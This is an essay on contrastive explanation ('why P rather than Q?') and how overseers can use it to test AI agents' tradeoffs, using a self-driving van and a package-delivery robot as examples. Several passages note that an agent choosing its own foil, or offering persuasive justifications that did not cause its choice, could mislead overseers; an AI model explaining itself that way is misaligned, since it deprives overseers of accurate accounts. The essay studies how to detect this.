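# Contrastive explanation as a test of an AI agent's tradeoffs

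## Contrastive questions and choices among several objectives

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q is an alternative that did not. It identifies what made P happen instead of Q. Philosophers of science developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists tested it on the everyday explanations people give each other, and computer scientists have since applied it to programs whose decisions need explaining.

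Contrastive explanation can help people examine the choices of AI agents whose aims conflict. A self-driving van may arrive sooner if it takes streets where it is more likely to hit something, so whoever programs or trains it sets, deliberately or not, how much delay to accept for a lower risk of collision. An overseer, meaning a person or body that must judge whether the agent's choices are acceptable, may never see that tradeoff in writing, but can ask why the van took one route rather than another. Ideally, the answer is specific enough that the overseer could find out if it were false.

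### Fact, foil and contrast class

The stock example is Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that that is where the money is. The anecdote is apocryphal (*50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, on the blog Evolving Thoughts), but the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used it in 1981 to examine what explanations explain. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than other places. His reply is true but doesn't answer the priest's question. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives to it" (quoted in Miller, 2018, *Contrastive Explanation*).

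Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls P the fact and Q the foil. Sutton and the priest agree on the fact but have different foils in mind. The contrast class, a term from van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), is the whole set of alternatives against which someone wants the fact explained.

Van Fraassen's example is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "apple", the question is why Adam did not eat some other fruit in the garden. With the stress on "eat", the question is why he did not hand the apple back to Eve. Hunger explains why he ate the apple instead of handing it back, but not why he chose it over other fruit. Van Fraassen, who credits the observation to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson, wrote the general form as "Why P in contrast to (other members of) X?", where X is the contrast class.

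Such a question presupposes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that at least one relevant answer is true. If the van took the quickest road available, then "why did you take a slow road rather than a quick one?" has no answer, and the right response is to reject the question. Van Fraassen also included a relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason the asker wants. Suppose a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. Normally this reply would be cheeky, since the father wants to hear something like "we are expecting company", but it may be what he needs if the two of them are rewiring the house. Similarly, an engineer and a city council might ask an agent the same question, with the same foil, and need different kinds of reasons.

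In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991), the psychologist Denis Hilton applied the idea to everyday explanation. He argued that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that people answer by comparing the case that happened with one that did not. People treat whatever the two cases share as background. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. The war with Japan was a necessary condition of that decision, but it does not explain why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional means, because it would have been at war either way. If the foil is instead dropping an atomic bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

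Miller (2017) brought this literature to computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller put contrast first among the main findings. According to the survey, people tend to ask why when an event strikes them as abnormal or unexpected, so the foil is usually what they had expected to happen, and stating it tells the explainer which part of the system they do not understand. A foil also reduces how much the explainer has to cover. In Miller's example, a program that classifies pictures of arthropods has to explain why it labelled one "spider" rather than "beetle". It need only cite the eight legs, where a beetle has six, and can leave out eyes, wings and stingers. However, people rarely state the foil, as Besch and Gerstenberg observe in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*,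 and an explainer who guesses it wrong answers a different question, as Sutton did.

The short answer has a drawback for an overseer. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and, when asked why, replies that putting the hand in a fire would be even more painful. His reply might explain why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he uses the knife at all. It therefore matters a good deal who chooses the foil, because an agent free to pick its own could compare its plan with something dreadful and still give an entirely true answer.

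Philosophers disagree about whether all explanation is contrastive, as Garfinkel and van Fraassen held, or whether "why P?" is the more basic question. Gijsbers argues that the two views differ little, because a contrastive explanation is part of a fuller explanation that nobody ever completes. Partial explanations can be enough for an overseer, provided they contrast the agent's choice with the right foils.

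### Planning with several objectives

Two cases usually differ in more than one respect. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton lists several questions that a fuller theory should answer, including what an explanation requires when differences work against each other. This is the normal situation for an agent with conflicting aims, which may have to choose between a safer road and a faster one.

Planning research usually describes such conflicts in terms of objectives and policies. An objective is one quantity that the agent tries to minimize or maximize, such as travel time or expected collisions. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that fixes the action it takes in each situation. For example, a policy might be to follow the ring road but leave at the second exit if traffic has stopped. Since the agent cannot know what traffic it will meet, it rates a policy by the results it expects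 on average. Here are three routes for the van, with invented figures.

| Route | Travel time (minutes) | Expected collisions per 10,000 trips | Score if a collision weighs 1 | Score if a collision weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 20 | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Ring road | 26 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Old road | 30 | 6 | 36 | 42 |

The old road is slower and more dangerous than the ring road, so nobody who cares only about these two objectives has a reason to take it. The town centre and the ring road are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route is better than either of them on one objective without being worse on the other.

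A common way to choose between them is a weighted sum. The planner multiplies each objective by a fixed weight, adds the results and takes the route with the lowest total. The last two columns show these totals with a weight of 1 on each minute and a weight of 1, then 2, on each expected collision. At the lower collision weight, the planner chooses the town centre, with a total of 29 against 30 for the ring road. At the higher one, it chooses the ring road, with 34 against 38. Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, since doubling both weights doubles every total and doesn't change the order.

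That ratio is the exchange rate, the most of one objective that the agent will give up for one unit of another. An exchange rate of 2 means that the van accepts up to two extra minutes on every trip to prevent one collision in 10,000 trips. Over 10,000 trips, the delay could total 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours of extra driving per collision prevented, which is a tradeoff that a city council could evaluate.

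If the van minimises a weighted sum, its choice between two Pareto-optimal routes puts a bound on its exchange rate. Write *t* for the weight on a minute and *c* for the weight on a collision. The ring road beats the town centre when 26*t* + 4*c* is less than 20*t* + 9*c*, or when *c*/*t* is greater than 6/5. So if the van takes the ring road rather than the town centre, its exchange rate is at least 1.2 minutes per collision. Asking why it took the ring road rather than the old road gives no such bound, because the ring road beats the old road at any positive weights. To learn about the tradeoff, the overseer has to pick a foil that beats the chosen route on at least one objective.

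A weighted sum also rules out some choices entirely. A fourth route that takes 24 minutes and has 8 expected collisions would also be Pareto-optimal, since no other route beats it on both counts. But no positive weights would make it the winner, because the town centre scores better at exchange rates up to 1.2 and the ring road scores better from 1.2 upwards. If the van takes this fourth route, it is not minimising a weighted sum of these two forecasts, whatever weights it reports. A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one objective always makes up for a loss on the other. Some philosophers deny this for options they call incommensurable, where neither is better and they are not equally good.

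### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Explaining the van's choice means saying what caused it, whereas justifying it means saying why it was the better option. Miller takes this distinction from the computer scientists Biran and Cotton, for whom a justification need not describe the process that produced the decision.

A justification for a choice can easily differ from an explanation of it. Suppose the van takes the ring road because a fault in its map marks the town centre as closed. "The ring road prevents five collisions and adds six minutes" is then a decent justification but a false explanation. Or suppose the van takes the town centre because someone set both weights to 1. Saying so is faithful, meaning that it is true of what produced the choice, but it doesn't establish whether anyone should have set the weights that way.

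Hilton conflates the justification for the decision to drop the atomic bomb with its cause. Hilton says the decision was justified because it saved hundreds of thousands of lives by sparing the Allies an island-by-island campaign, and then counts this same consideration as the cause. But lives saved afterwards cannot have caused an earlier decision. At most, an expectation of saving them did, and one would have to look at the deliberations to find out. Whether the expectation was correct and whether it would have been a good enough reason are separate questions.

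Lipton's account concerns causes. Under its central rule, the difference condition, the answer must be a cause of P that had no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. The cause need not be a good reason and could be a fault in the map. Philosophers of action have developed a parallel idea about reasons. Justin Snedegar argues in *Contrastive Reasons* (2017) that a consideration is a reason for an action only relative to a set of alternatives. On this view, the ring road's low collision rate can be a reason to take it rather than drive through the town centre, without being a reason to take it rather than leave the van in the depot.

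Overseers usually want both a justification for the agent's choice and a true account of what caused it. A justification that played no part in producing the choice is a poor guide to what the agent will do later, and knowing the true causes does not settle whether to let the agent continue. Designers of the explanations may care more about the justification. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, so a less likely explanation may serve better if it is more convincing. Favoring the convincing explanation may be reasonable for a designer who wants people to act in some beneficial way, but an overseer trying to find out what the agent does should be wary of it.

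### What an overseer can test

Suppose the van answers that it took the ring road rather than the town centre because doing so prevents five expected collisions per 10,000 trips and adds six minutes to each trip, and that it accepts up to two minutes of delay per collision prevented. Many people would prefer a cause, such as children crossing near a school, to a rate; Miller's survey found that statistics satisfy people less than causes do. But an overseer can check more of the answer when it includes numbers.

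An overseer who doubts that the answer is faithful can test it. At two minutes per collision, a six-minute delay is worth accepting only if it prevents more than three collisions. If new crossings cut the town centre's expected collisions from nine to six, and the van's forecasts took account of them, the ring road would prevent only two. The van should then switch to the town centre. If it stays on the ring road, something other than the stated tradeoff is determining its route.

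The overseer may also doubt that anyone wants these weights. Experiments on the van cannot settle this, because the van's reported exchange rate of 2 could be completely accurate even if the council would have chosen 1 or 5 after thinking about those 333 hours.

The predicted consequences may also be wrong. The figures of four and nine are forecasts, so a van could accurately report that it relied on them, apply weights that everybody endorses, and still take the more dangerous road. Accident records would eventually reveal the error, but slowly, because even at nine collisions per 10,000 trips, the van averages more than 1,100 trips per collision.

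## Why Monash rather than Oxford: Lipton's account of a choice

Lipton developed the difference condition partly by criticising an example from the American philosopher David Lewis, who visited Monash University in Melbourne in 1979. Lewis wrote in 1986 that he went there rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. Another cause of the trip was his wish to go somewhere he had good friends, as he did at Monash. But he also had good friends at Oxford, so that wish does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

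Lipton accepted both of these verdicts but disagreed with Lewis about the rule behind them. The rule affects what an overseer can learn from an AI agent, because it determines which causes of a decision the agent can leave out and still answer the question.

### The rules Lipton rejected

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?" To answer it, one would explain both why Lewis went to Monash and why he did not go to Oxford. Lipton discusses a version in which, after explaining the trip to Monash, one need only add that Lewis could not be in two places at once. If that were enough, anything that explained P against one incompatible foil would explain it against every other. Suppose that Johnson, an altitude specialist, wins a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who has no particular talent for thin air,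 but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also an altitude specialist.

In another of Lipton's examples, he saw the play *Jumpers* one night when *Candide* was on elsewhere. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it does not explain why he went out at all. This conflicts with Temple's view, on which every answer to "why P rather than Q?" includes an explanation of P. John Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this implausible, since a preference only ranks the options. Someone who loathes both Clinton and Trump may vote for Clinton because they dislike Trump more, but this does not explain why they did not vote for a third candidate.

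Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, also finds a logical fault in the conjunction. Suppose that Willie Sutton had to rob exactly one of three places: a bank, a candy store or a bar. Then "he robbed the bank and not the candy store" and "he robbed the bank and not the bar" are both equivalent to "he robbed the bank", so on Temple's view the two contrastive questions would have the same answer. But Sutton may have passed over the candy store because it held less money, and the bar because its owner kept a weapon and was willing to use it.

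None of this requires every explanation to be contrastive. Lipton was agnostic about that, and Eric Barnes, who wrote on fact and foil in 1994, suggested only that explanations that appear non-contrastive are "often" contrastive, as Gijsbers reports.

Lewis's own rule works better than Temple's. Under his rule, we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Monash's invitation qualifies because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. The rule excludes the wish to be near friends, which would have helped cause a trip to Oxford too.

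Lipton objects by changing the story so that Oxford also invites Lewis. Monash's invitation then no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it still passes Lewis's test, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. One could revise the test to consider kinds of cause, asking whether *an* invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford. That gives the right result when both universities invite him, but the wrong one in the original story, where only Monash did. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been a cause of any trip to Oxford, so the revised test rejects the good explanation that Monash invited him.

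### The difference condition

Lipton compares the causes of the fact with what actually happened in the case of the foil. In his 1990 wording, which Miller quotes, an answer must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", made up of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...". Here P is Lewis going to Monash, and not-Q is his not going to Oxford. If only Monash invited him, its invitation explains the contrast, because it was a cause of his going there and the history of his not going to Oxford contains no invitation from Oxford. If both universities invited him, the corresponding event is present, so Monash's invitation does not explain the contrast.

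Miller states the two rules in symbols. H(P) stands for the events that led to P, H(not-Q) for the actual events behind Q's not happening, and H(Q) for the events that would have led to Q. Lewis requires one event *c* that caused P and belongs to H(P) but not to H(Q). Lipton requires both an event *c* in H(P) that caused P and a counterpart *c′* that is missing from H(not-Q). In the Monash case, *c* is Monash's invitation and *c′* is the invitation Oxford did not send.

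The condition resembles the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's rule for finding causes by experiment. Mill compared a case where an effect occurs with one where it does not. If the cases differ in only one possible cause, and it is present where the effect occurs, then it is a cause of the effect. Lipton's example is paresis, a paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, and the only plausible difference in their medical histories is that Smith had syphilis, then syphilis is a cause of paresis. Lipton says the ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in a world where he never had syphilis. Nobody can observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead.

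A foil helps in a similar way with explanations. On Lipton's account, asking why Lewis went to Monash often means asking what would have been different beforehand if he had not gone. That question is very vague, because he could have done any number of other things. Naming Oxford as the foil narrows the alternatives, which Lipton calls focusing.

It also does what he calls fixing, which means holding constant whatever the two cases have in common. Suppose India has a famine after a drought, in a year when its government has no food reserves. If the government had no reserves in other years either, the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in those years, because the question holds the lack of reserves fixed. If someone asks instead why the famine struck India rather than other countries with a drought, the question holds the drought fixed, and the lack of reserves is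 the explanation. People can fix what the two cases share without knowing what it is. Lipton counts this as a neat feature of contrastive questions, but it causes trouble for overseers, as the van's weights will show.

### What Lipton left open

Lipton calls his account "clearly too simple as it stands". It leaves open, for example, what makes an event the corresponding one. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton says that people can usually tell which absence is relevant, but he would like a principled analysis.

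When an agent works from numbers, it is less obvious what counts as an absence. The van has collision forecasts for both roads, four for the ring road and nine for the town centre, so what the town centre lacks is an *equally low* forecast. Lipton's own examples sometimes need this reading. To explain why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, we have to say that her essay was better than his, not just that it was good.

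Lipton also concedes that the condition works smoothly only where there are two actual instances to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second instance in which the temperature didn't rise. The van also makes only one trip, but if it scored both roads before setting out, there are two actual assessments to compare. If an agent goes straight from a camera image to turning the wheel, without assessing the other road, there is no second assessment, and an explanation of its choice has to rely on a hypothetical history.

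He also asks whether an absence is enough by itself, or whether the missing event must be one that would have helped cause the foil. Some requirement like this seems necessary, because if Lewis would have thrown away any letter from Oxford, Oxford's failure to write made no difference to where he went.

The most important open question for an overseer concerns differences that work against each other. Suppose Lewis was willing to turn up uninvited but liked to be asked, and Oxford did not ask him but would have paid him more. Monash's invitation was a cause of his going there and had no counterpart from Oxford, so it satisfies the condition. The higher salary was also a difference, but it favoured Oxford. It was not a cause of his going to Monash, so the condition does not strictly require anyone to mention it.

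A more candid answer would list both differences, but it still wouldn't show how much the invitation mattered to Lewis compared with the money. He could give the same answer whether he would have gone to Oxford for another $500 or turned down another $50,000.

Every tradeoff has this structure. The van can accurately report that the ring road is safer and slower without revealing its exchange rate between safety and time. Lipton's condition is not enough for an overseer to learn about this rate. The overseer also needs, for example, an inference from the plans the agent rejected, or a rule for opposed differences, which researchers have proposed for learned agents whose reward comes in named parts.

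### Why shared weights drop out

The van's weights are among the causes of its choice, since a collision weight of 1 rather than 2 would have sent it through the town centre. But the van applies the same weights to both roads, so they are part of both the history of its taking the ring road and the history of its not taking the town centre. The difference condition therefore excludes them, as it excludes Lewis's wish to be near friends. An overseer who asks why the van took one road rather than the other is in effect asking to hold the weights fixed, perhaps without knowing what they are.

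Sober thinks that the condition is wrong to exclude causes like these. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because he believed that it had more money and wanted as much money as possible. The belief and the want together caused him to choose the bank and also caused him to pass over the candy store. Sober calls this a common cause and concludes that an explanation need not cite separate histories for the fact and the foil. His own rule says that X explains why P rather than Q if three things hold:

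- X, P and not-Q are all true.
- X adequately describes events or processes that caused P and also caused not-Q.
- Given X, P was more probable than Q.

This rule treats the friends and the weights differently. If Lewis had equally good friends at both universities, his wish to be near them made Monash no more probable than Oxford, so it still explains nothing. The van's weights alone favour neither road, but if the van minimises its weighted sum, the weights and the forecasts together make the ring road certain, so the weights are part of the explanation after all. The rule also limits what can be explained about an agent that chooses at random. Suppose that the van takes the ring road with probability 0.8 and the town centre with probability 0.2. When it takes the town centre, those probabilities do not explain why it did so rather than take the ring road, just as a coin's bias towards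 tails does not explain why it landed heads.

The theatre example supports Sober here. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays was the same whichever theatre he was thinking about, yet he says that it explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, says that the answer itself contains a contrast, because Lipton prefers contemporary plays to older ones. That seems right, but the preference explains the choice only because one play was contemporary and the other was not. A full answer would give both the preference and the difference between the plays, but people usually state whichever part the questioner is missing. Someone who knows nothing about the plays may need to be told that *Jumpers* is the contemporary one, while an overseer who already has the forecasts needs the weights.

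So an overseer would do better to demand answers that satisfy Sober's rule, not just Lipton's. The van would then have to say enough for the ring road to come out ahead, which it cannot do by listing opposed differences. But it could still avoid stating its exact rate. Given the forecasts, "more than 1.2 minutes per collision" is enough to favor the ring road, and that answer is true both of a van that would accept two minutes and of one that would accept 200.

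### Comparing two agents or two times

The weights can explain the choice even on Lipton's condition if the overseer changes the foil. Suppose a second van has the same two roads and the same forecasts, but takes the town centre because its collision weight is 1. The first van's weight of 2 explains why it took the ring road when the second van did not, because that weight was a cause of its choice and the second van's history contains no equally high weight. A comparison over time can work in the same way, if the van used to take the town centre and changed after an update. So can a comparison with different priorities, as when a council asks why the van chose as it did rather than as it would have chosen with a collision weight of 1.

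Miller helps make this exact by distinguishing two types of question. A counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", concerns one situation and has a hypothetical foil. A bi-factual question, "why P but Q?", asks why P actually occurred in one situation and Q in another. (An earlier version of the paper calls these alternative and congruent questions.) Miller defines answers to both using structural causal models, which consist of variables and functions that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. A model of the van might have variables for the forecasts and the route taken, and a function that adds each road's minutes to twice its expected collisions and picks the road with the lower total.

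In this model, the weight of 2 is part of the function. A counterfactual question stays within one model, so its answer can cite the values of variables, such as the forecast of nine collisions, but not a difference in the function. Under the definitions in Miller (2018), an answer can cite a difference between functions, such as the difference between the two vans' weights, only when the question compares two models.

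However, whoever builds the model decides whether something counts as a variable or as part of a function. If a modeller made the collision weight a variable, a history where it was 1 would be one way of arriving at the town centre, and a counterfactual answer could cite it. An overseer should therefore ask what can vary in the model behind an explanation. If the agent's designers built the weights into a function, the agent's answers to rather-than questions will omit them, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

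Computer scientists have done little work on bi-factual questions. Miller knew of no earlier work on explaining why a system did one thing this time and another thing last time, though people do want to know. In one study, some clinicians using an AI diagnosis tool in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

Petri Ylikoski, a philosopher of social science, argues that Lipton treated two kinds of question as one. When fact and foil are incompatible outcomes of one process, as with Lewis's trip, the foil is imaginary. When they are outcomes of two processes, as with Smith and Jones, both cases are actual, and Ylikoski calls the second case a surrogate for a counterfactual claim about the first. Lipton can accept much of this, since he too says Jones serves as a surrogate for a Smith without paresis.

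Gijsbers goes further and argues that the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. We answer both with the same generalisation, that people with untreated syphilis get paresis and others do not, but we have to apply it twice. (Gijsbers sets aside the fact that most people with syphilis never develop paresis.) By contrast, we need to apply "whoever writes the best essay wins" only once to explain why one entrant won rather than another. Gijsbers thinks Lipton missed this distinction, and so mistook the need for an extra explanation for a special difficulty of contrastive explanations.

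If Gijsbers is right, the same generalisation has to cover both vans, so it cannot include the weights of either one. "Vans take the road with the lowest total of minutes plus twice the expected collisions" fails because it is false of the second van. A generalisation that is true of both is "Each van takes the road with the lowest total under its own weights", but an answer that uses it must also include each van's weights. This generalisation is also more useful to an overseer, who can apply it to a third van with different weights.

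These comparisons are only as good as the match between the two cases. If the second van also has a different map, the map may explain the different routes. Close enough matches are rare among people, but engineers can often copy a program, change one weight and run it again on the same forecasts. That comes close to the ideal experiment Lipton thought nobody could perform, in which a case serves as its own comparison. The experiment is harder with an agent that has learned its tradeoff from examples, because there may be no single number to change.

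### Things that did not happen

*Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) objects that Lipton's wording only admits causes that are present in the history of the fact. Suppose Daisy's houseplant died because she did not water it. Watering is absent from the history of the plant's death and would have been present in the history of its survival, the reverse of what Lipton requires. The paper therefore amends the condition so that an answer may also cite something missing from the history of the fact if a corresponding event is present in the history of the foil.

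They concede that the amendment could look pedantic, since Lipton may have meant something like it. They think it is more important that fact and foil can be swapped. Suppose one person on a beach goes into the water to help a struggling swimmer, while another stays on the sand. The first person's confidence in the water explains why they went in when the other did not, and the second person's lack of confidence explains why they stayed when the first went in. Likewise, either Monash's invitation or Oxford's failure to send one can explain Lewis's trip.

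If absences count as causes, there seem to be far too many causes. For example, the Queen did not water Daisy's plant either. Lewis was willing to say that all such absences are causes, but that most are not worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues reply that the foil rules most of them out from the start. Here the foil is a plant that survives with Daisy looking after it and nobody else helping, so only her failure to water it differs between the two histories. This also partly answers Lipton's question about corresponding events. A letter from Cambridge would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford, so its absence is irrelevant.

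They also describe a way to refute a claim about an absence. Their test of difference closure is to make the history of the fact just like that of the foil and see whether the foil follows. Daisy's housekeeper might admit that he did not water the plant but deny that this killed it, because Daisy had overwatered it for months and it already had botrytis, a fungal disease that would have killed it anyway. An overseer could apply the same test to the van. If the van gives the lack of a free loading bay as its reason for avoiding the town centre, the overseer can free one up and see whether the van changes its route.

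The test is less straightforward when the foil never happened, because someone has to decide where its imagined history departs from the real one. In another example from Lavelle and colleagues, a phone call about a job interview distracted Clover, who left the milk out, and it went off. The milk went off because she did not put it back in the fridge, or because the phone rang. Lavelle and colleagues say that these can both be true, though the phone call might be the better explanation. Similarly, a van might avoid the town centre because it received no report that the road had reopened, which might in turn be because somebody had switched off the traffic feed. An overseer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know that the feed was switched off.

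An objective that the agent lacks is harder to detect. Suppose the ring road passes a hospital, and the van's designers never gave it an objective for noise. This gap affects how the van assesses both roads, so a comparison between them leaves it out, just as it leaves out the weights, unless the imagined history goes back to the van's design. If a second van counts noise and takes the town centre, the amended condition allows an overseer to cite the missing objective as the explanation. But the overseer would first have to think of comparing the first van with one that counts noise.

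## A delivery robot that compares its route with the ones it rejected

An agent can satisfy Lipton's difference condition by listing how two plans differ, without revealing how much of one objective it would give up for another. If it also reports what each rejected plan would have gained and lost, an overseer can work out limits on that amount. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes an early system that reports these gains and losses.

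The example is a mobile robot that delivers packages inside a building and has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and not intrude on people. Its map shows the obstacles and the public, semi-private and private areas, and it can drive at full or half speed. At full speed it may hit something wherever there are obstacles, and it counts as very intrusive in a private area. A direct route past people's offices can therefore be the fastest but do badly on the other two objectives.

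### How the system finds the foils

The planner treats the delivery as a Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions under uncertainty. The model lists the states the robot could be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. For every state and action, the designers also specify how to calculate the expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total of

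*k*₁ × travel time + *k*₂ × collisions + *k*₃ × intrusiveness,

where the *k*s are fixed positive weights. This is the van's weighted sum with a third term.

Once it has a policy, the system searches for an alternative that does better on each objective. For travel time, the search works like this:

1. Subtract a minimum improvement from the chosen policy's expected travel time, to get a time limit.
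2. Reduce the weight on travel time almost to zero and leave the other weights alone.
3. Find the policy with the lowest weighted sum among those that meet the time limit.

The result is Pareto-optimal. Any policy that beat it on one objective without doing worse on another would also meet the time limit and have a lower total, so the search would have found that policy instead. The small remaining weight on time breaks ties in favor of the faster policy. The system repeats the search for collisions and intrusiveness, which produces at most three foils. If no policy improves on an objective, the system reports that the chosen policy is already the best on it.

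The usual way of solving a problem with such a limit can produce a policy that picks actions at random, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two corridors. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out random policies because the robot makes each delivery only once and a fixed route is easier to describe.

A template then turns each comparison into text. The text gives the improvement the robot could have made, the route that would have made it, and what would have got worse. It ends with the conclusion that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. In an example from *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), the robot plans a route that takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive. The rejected route takes 4 minutes, but has 0.4 expected collisions and is very intrusive.

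The system looks for the foil after the planner has chosen a route, so the planner may not have assessed the foil separately, even though the template's words "I decided not to do that" suggest that the robot considered it and turned it down. The answer is still faithful about the tradeoff because Sukkerd and colleagues built the system to use the same model and weights for planning and explaining. Under those weights, the foil's total is at least as high as the chosen route's, and if it had been lower, the planner would not have chosen that route. This is not evidence that other agents' explanations are faithful, for example those of an agent that generates its explanations separately from its choices.

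### What a rejected route reveals about the exchange rate

In another example from Sukkerd and colleagues, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it has 0.4 more expected collisions. If the two routes are equally intrusive, this puts a lower limit on the robot's exchange rate, as the choice of the ring road did for the van. If *r* is that rate in minutes per collision, 0.4*r* must be at least 5, so the answer commits the robot to a rate of at least 12.5 minutes per collision.

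Like the van's answer, this one sets no upper limit on *r*. To get one, the overseer needs a foil that is safer than the chosen route. Suppose the robot also rejects a route that takes 4 minutes longer and has 0.1 fewer expected collisions. Then 0.1*r* is at most 4, so *r* is at most 40. If the robot had chosen the safest route, there would be no such foil, and no answer about this delivery could set an upper limit.

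An overseer who knows both limits can predict some of the robot's later choices. Suppose the robot has to choose between a quicker route and a safer one. The break-even rate is the number of extra minutes the safer route takes divided by the number of collisions it avoids.

| Extra minutes on the safer route | Expected collisions avoided | Break-even rate (minutes per collision) | Choice implied by the two answers |
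|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | Safer route |
| 5 | 0.2 | 25 | Either |
| 6 | 0.1 | 60 | Quicker route |

If the robot takes the quicker route in the first case, its rate is at most 10, which contradicts its first answer. If it takes the safer route in the last case, its rate is at least 60, which contradicts its second answer. Either choice in the middle case is consistent with both answers, so that case doesn't test them. It does narrow the range, to between 25 and 40 if the robot takes the safer route or between 12.5 and 25 if it takes the quicker one. The narrower range makes more of the robot's later choices testable.

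A contradiction shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Someone may have changed the weights between the two deliveries, the robot may have used different forecasts from the ones it reported, or its choice may have depended on something the answers left out. The overseer should also check that the exchange rate was supposed to stay the same, because planners often rescale their objectives before adding them up.

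*What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, 2024) describes a planner for a similar robot that divides each route's cost on an objective by the lowest cost that any route on the map achieves. On the paper's small example map, the fastest route takes about 3.4 units of travel time and the lowest collision cost is 1. With a weight of 0.25 on time and 0.5 on collisions, one unit of collision cost is worth about 6.8 units of travel time. If every distance on the map doubled, it would be worth about 13.7 with the same weights. Sukkerd and colleagues also normalise their objectives, so the limits of 12.5 and 40 carry over to another building only if the scaling stays the same.

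Rescaling also makes the weights hard to interpret directly. There are reasons to show people what an agent is optimising. For example, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach an agent more efficiently if they understand where it has misunderstood what they want. But printing the robot's weights would not help an overseer much, because a collision weight of 0.5 means little without the scale. A building manager can more easily judge a trade of 5 minutes against 0.4 collisions. The manager might think 12.5 minutes per collision is generous for a cardboard box and far too little for a person, in which case the designers should not have treated the two kinds of collision as one objective.

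### More than two objectives

Garlan's example is harder to interpret because the foil is worse in two ways. It saves 1 minute but adds 0.2 expected collisions and is more intrusive. Let *c* be the number of minutes the robot would give up to avoid one collision, and *v* the number it would give up to avoid the extra intrusiveness. Rejecting the foil implies only that 0.2*c* + *v* is at least 1. If the robot barely cared about intrusiveness, a collision would have to be worth about 5 minutes or more. But if avoiding the extra intrusiveness is worth at least a minute, a collision could be worth any amount, however small.

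On a graph with *c* on one axis and *v* on the other, the answer rules out the triangle below a sloping line. Suppose that the robot also rejects a detour that takes 3 minutes longer, avoids 0.1 expected collisions and reduces intrusiveness by the same amount *v*. Then 0.1*c* + *v* is at most 3, which rules out everything above a second line. The wide band between the two lines still includes robots that would give up almost 30 minutes to avoid a collision and robots that would give up a few seconds. An overseer who mainly wants to know about collisions needs a foil that matches the chosen route on intrusiveness, or more comparisons to narrow the band.

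The same reasoning works for any number of objectives. Each foil gives one inequality, in which the weighted differences between the foil and the chosen plan must add up to at least zero. This rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights. The robot's actual weights must lie in the region left after all its answers.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses this geometry to design a kind of driving test for robots. The tester asks a robot which of two trajectories it prefers, and each answer rules out part of the space of weights. The tester only needs to establish that any plan the robot would consider best is also best by the human's standards, which doesn't require finding the exact weights. Similarly, if a building manager would be happy with any rate between 12.5 and 40 minutes per collision, the delivery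 robot's two answers are precise enough.

Many possible questions are redundant because their answers rule out nothing that other answers haven't already ruled out. In a small simulated world with an island surrounded by water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions. One checked that the robot would rather finish at its goal than travel over more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water. In a driving simulation with artificial human preferences, one test reached perfect accuracy with six questions selected from 100. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

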